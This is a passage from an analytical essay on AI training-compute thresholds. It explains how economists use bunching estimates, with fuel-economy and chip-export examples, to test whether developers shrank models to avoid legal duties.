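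Anthropic uses its compute figures to support a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers in the United States. This would match the European threshold and cover more of the models that now fall below California's. The lower threshold would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year, so a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset roughly two years of progress.

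David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that small companies and independent developers would bear the cost of rules meant for advanced AI, while large companies could absorb it more easily. He said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models.

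If Anthropic's figures are right, that comparison exaggerates the gap for some of the strongest models. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But his concern about cost is reasonable. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Requiring an audit of every such model could add substantially to its budget.

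Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law with no additional condition on company size. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. That condition would exempt most of the small developers he wants to protect, although some might still face costs if their customers or investors began to expect the same precautions.

Everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News, and it can pay for audits more easily than a start-up can. Companies that sell large models in Europe already face duties at 10²⁵, so an American threshold at the same level would add less to their costs. But Anthropic's internal model from November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If those scores are a fair guide,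 a limit based on the index could stop Anthropic before OpenAI, although OpenAI's best unreleased model has no published score.

OpenAI would benefit from a loss limit if its advantage lay in RL, or if the limit were high enough for it to finish its next models but low enough to hold back a rival. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether either condition holds, because the companies measure loss differently. Publishing the figures also had a drawback for OpenAI, because it gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and lighter rules for start-ups would favour investors like him.

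## Measuring whether thresholds changed what was built

Nobody can yet test Kaplan's prediction that a loss limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, because no developer has faced such a limit. But chip export controls and training-compute thresholds have been in force long enough to have had effects. Economists can look for these effects with a method they have used to study car makers that redesign vehicles to fall on the more favourable side of a regulatory threshold. The method works fairly well for chips but badly for AI models, because there are few models and developers keep model sizes secret.

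### Counting products near a line

Economists call the method a bunching estimate. If a rule applies to products of size 100 and above, a maker who planned one of size 104 has a reason to shrink it to 99. Unusually many products will then fall just below the line, and unusually few just above it. To measure this, a researcher counts products in narrow size ranges, sets aside the ranges near the line, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The researcher then extends the curve across the gap to estimate how many products would be there if nobody had responded to the line. The difference between the actual and expected numbers is the estimated response.

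In this invented example, the rule starts at 100:

| Size | Products counted | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 58 | 40 | +18 |
| 100–109 | 17 | 35 | −18 |
| 110–119 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 120–129 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The researcher leaves out the two ranges next to the threshold and fits a straight line to the other counts, which fall by 5 from one range to the next. The line predicts 40 products just below the threshold and 35 just above it. The actual counts are 58 and 17, which suggests that makers shrank about half of the products they would otherwise have built between 100 and 109. The shortfall above the threshold matters as much as the excess below it, because if customers simply liked products of size 95, makers would probably have shifted to that size from both smaller and larger sizes.

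How much a researcher can learn also depends on the form of the rule. An income tax has what economists call a kink where its rate rises, because the higher rate applies only to income above that point. At a notch, crossing the line by even a little makes the whole bill jump. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2020) finds that bunching at a notch, unlike bunching at a kink, can reveal how strongly people respond even if the researcher assumes nothing about the shape of the underlying distribution. Compute thresholds are notches, because a developer barely over the line takes on the full set of duties, so they suit the method in this respect.

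### Fuel-economy ratings and heavier cars

American law contains several notches for cars. The Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal tax on new cars with poor fuel economy, rises in steps, and the mandatory label on new cars gives fuel economy in whole miles per gallon. A tiny improvement can therefore cut the tax or raise the label's figure by one. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that automakers precisely adjusted their cars' ratings to just qualify for the better treatment.

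Japanese makers responded by changing a different feature of the car, its weight. Japan sets a lower fuel-economy target for heavier cars, and the target falls in steps. Under the standard that applied until 2009, it dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 once a car weighed 1,520 kilograms. A maker had to meet the average target for all the cars it sold, and it could lower that average by making a car just heavy enough to reach the next step.

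Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined about 1,100 to 1,700 versions of new cars on sale in Japan each year from 2001 to 2013. They counted the cars in 10-kilogram weight ranges and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the range at each step. Because the extra cars at a step would otherwise have been lighter, they raised the curve for lighter cars until the expected and actual totals matched. They assumed that no maker had moved a car up by more than one step, which probably makes their estimate of the added weight too low.

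Ito and Sallee found 3.75 times as many cars as expected at 1,520 kilograms and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. They concluded that makers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 per cent of cars. The 10 per cent seems to describe the old standard, since their figures for each step of the new one add up to about 6 per cent. The policy was meant to save fuel, but heavier cars burn more of it. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to other people in a crash, and Ito and Sallee put the cost of that danger at roughly $1 billion a year.

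The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching is that the bunches moved when the standard changed. In 2009 the government introduced new steps at different weights, and the bunches shifted to them. Buyers' tastes are an unlikely explanation, because any preference for cars of exactly 1,520 kilograms would have had to change along with the regulations.

Even with this much data, some of the estimates are weak. At the 1,020-kilogram step for kei cars, a Japanese class of very small cars, Ito and Sallee found 2.3 times as many cars as expected, but the standard error was just as large because few kei cars weighed that much. The method also measures only the effect of where the steps are. The curve shows what makers would have built under an equally demanding standard without steps, but not what they would have built with no standard. A bunching study of the AI Act likewise could not show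 whether the law as a whole had reduced investment in AI.

Companies may also respond to a threshold without bunching at it. Ito and Sallee cite work by Becker and Henderson on the American Clean Air Act, which restricts industry in the most polluted counties but exempts small firms. Becker and Henderson found that firms located in unregulated counties, but found no evidence that they stayed small to escape the rules. A developer that moves spending from training to inference could similarly end up far from the compute threshold, and a search for bunching would miss it.

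### Why chips are easier

Chip makers publish their chips' specifications, and Epoch AI keeps a catalogue of more than 170 AI chips. A researcher could calculate each chip's total processing performance and count how many fall just under 2,400 or 4,800, before and after the October 2023 rule. A chip from 2017 was not designed around thresholds set six years later, so the older chips would show how many to expect there without the rule. But the catalogue has too few chips to fit a curve, because hardly any would fall in a narrow range.

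A researcher hardly needs the curve to measure how Nvidia's chips changed, because the chip it would otherwise have exported exists. The A800 is an A100 with slower links, and that difference is the response to the rule. Nvidia also said that the A800 met the government's test. Researchers have no such original for comparison when a developer planned an AI model at one size and trained it at another.

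The redesign also gives some idea of what it cost Nvidia to comply. From 2009 Japan paid a subsidy on each car whose fuel economy exceeded a target for its weight. Ito and Sallee used carmakers' choices between adding weight and improving fuel economy to estimate what each cost. Nvidia had a similar choice in 2022 between slower links and slower arithmetic. It chose slower links, presumably because its customers would mind them less.

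A chip that falls just below a threshold may predate the rule that set it. AMD's MI325X falls just under the January 2026 threshold, but AMD was already selling it by then, so researchers should not count it as a response to the rule.

It is harder to tell what buyers did instead. Townhall reports, without giving a source, that Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The first figure counts chips and the second measures computing power, but a Chinese supplier could have doubled its shipments in a market growing that fast even without American controls.

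### Models near 10²⁵ operations

For AI models, the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the obvious one to check, because California's threshold of 10²⁶ is newer and far fewer models have reached it. Epoch AI believes that 33 models had reached 10²⁵ by mid-2025, and it gives compute estimates for most of them. Six of those estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. A developer trying to avoid the European duties would have stopped just below the threshold. At least a few developers evidently did not think avoiding the duties was worth a slightly smaller training run, although some of these models came out before the duties existed.

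Some models also fall just below the 10²⁵ line. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with 6.3 × 10²⁴. But Meta also trained a Llama model with 3.8 × 10²⁵, so it was not treating 10²⁵ as a ceiling. The smaller model's total is what one would expect from training 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, so the legal threshold isn't needed to explain it.

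A proper count would require accurate compute figures, which are scarce. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that the makers of most well-known commercial models do not disclose their training compute. Where Epoch AI has no better information, it estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, which wrongly placed the model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

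Errors of that size would hide most bunching. Suppose ten developers each cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to 9 × 10²⁴. With typical errors, estimates for their models would range from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, and several would appear to be above the threshold. The cut would be a quarter of the planned run, while the estimates could easily be off by half or more. By contrast, makers in the Japanese study added about 110 kilograms to cars whose weight Ito and Sallee knew to within 10 kilograms.

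A researcher's assumption can also put a model over the threshold. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP anyway, because it outperformed Inflection-2, which Inflection had reported training with that much compute. One of the six models just above the threshold may therefore belong just below it. Because the thresholds are round numbers, developers that round their compute figures for announcements can also create a false cluster exactly at the threshold.

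Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* separates compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Using only the reported figures would leave a researcher with fewer models, and the sample would not be random because companies choose whether to publish their figures. A company that had reduced a training run's compute to avoid a threshold's requirements might prefer not to publish.

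The data's coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI built its list by searching for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it searched less thoroughly for models below that threshold. It names 22 more models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Its wider collection is limited to models that are notable in some way, and it had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable new models in 2023.

The samples are also small. Suppose a researcher expected three models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ and found five. If such models appear at random, five or more would turn up about 18 per cent of the time even if no developer were avoiding the threshold. If the researcher expected 300 and found 500, chance would not be a plausible explanation. By comparison, Ito and Sallee had more than 17,000 entries for cars, counting each version once a year.

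### Forecasts as a comparison

A researcher could compare the number of models above the threshold with a forecast made before the law, instead of looking at models close to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) contains such a forecast, published before California enacted SB 53. Grok-3, which xAI released that February, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI extended existing trends and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

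A good deal of avoidance could occur without pushing the count outside that range. If the count is 15, avoidance might have halved it, or investment might have grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. The forecast for the European threshold has the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If developers built 150 but would have built 300 without the law, the result would still be within the forecast.

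The forecasts also count training runs, which are not always what the law regulates. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. If a developer stopped pre-training new models and kept improving an old one, the count would fall, whatever the developer's reason.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Timing provides another test, since a company cannot respond to a rule that nobody has yet proposed. OpenAI's 2025 models show how far training compute can depart from its trend without such a rule. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to keep pace. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵, and GPT-5 probably used less, which would be less than a fifteenth of what the trend implied.

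No strict limit at 10²⁶ came into force in early 2025, though if one had, this would look like a dramatic success for it or a dramatic case of substitution. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California's law did not take effect until January 2026. Europe's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, but their threshold is 10²⁵, which OpenAI had already passed with GPT-4.

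Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a commercial explanation. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra spending on post-training unusually effective. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

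OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who thinks OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

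Regulation is not among these reasons. Epoch AI was writing from outside the company and may have missed it, since OpenAI might have foreseen a law like California's after the governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4.5 used less than 10²⁶ operations, so OpenAI could have trained a successor with the same amount of compute without reaching the threshold. Competition and cost explain the smaller training run well enough.

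Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A record of final training runs alone would miss this projected increase and suggest that OpenAI was cutting its compute.

Most leading models from other developers also used fewer than 10²⁶ operations before any state had made that threshold law. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ is therefore weak evidence that the threshold changed what was built.

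### Subtracting better algorithms

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a researcher has to subtract this trend before attributing a smaller model to a law. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of a threefold fall per year. The tenfold saving in pre-training compute from reasoning methods may have come on top of that, though Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

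Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and matched its performance a year later with 5 × 10²⁵, a fourfold reduction. At the historical rate of threefold a year, better algorithms would have reduced the total to about 6.7 × 10²⁵, and a threshold might explain the further cut of a quarter. If the usual rate were fourfold, better algorithms would account for the whole reduction. If the developer had also adopted reasoning methods during the year, 5 × 10²⁵ would be more than expected.

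The two estimates should not simply be multiplied together, because nobody knows how much they overlap. They are also industry averages, and a particular company may be ahead or behind. Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms but treats the details as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot calculate its own rate.

### The missing records

No developer has said that it kept a model small to avoid a legal duty, and no published study has identified a case. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because a company that admitted it would invite a stricter law. Nvidia, by contrast, had to tell customers and investors that its chips for China were legal. Still, most of the duties so far cost little compared with a frontier training run, and commercial reasons explain the best-known case of a smaller model. Thresholds have probably had little effect on model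 size so far, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in the data.

To do better, a researcher would need each developer's compute broken down by project, with the planned and actual amounts for each training run. Suppose that developers had planned 40 runs slightly above a threshold and finished 12 of them below it. Runs shrink for many reasons, so the researcher would also take 40 runs planned slightly above some figure with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁵. If four of those finished below that figure, about eight of the 12 cuts would need another explanation, and the threshold would be the obvious candidate. (These figures are invented too.)

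The records would also have to separate the stages of development, to distinguish a developer that moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning on the same project from one that cut the project. Experiments need their own entry because, according to Epoch AI, press reports suggest that they took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than final training runs and serving customers. Europe's rules will produce some of these figures, because providers should estimate a model's compute before the main run, but providers can leave out failed experiments. Inference is the largest gap, since the thresholds that Ansari reviewed attach no duty to it and give companies no reason to record it. The logs of chip-hours that Dean and Larsen propose would cover all of these uses.

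Every entry would also need a date, because a cut that a company made before legislators proposed a rule cannot be a response to it. A cut made the week after a bill passed should be examined more closely. Records from before a rule are the most useful, because once a company has adjusted to a threshold, it can plan small runs from the start, and its later plans will show no cut.
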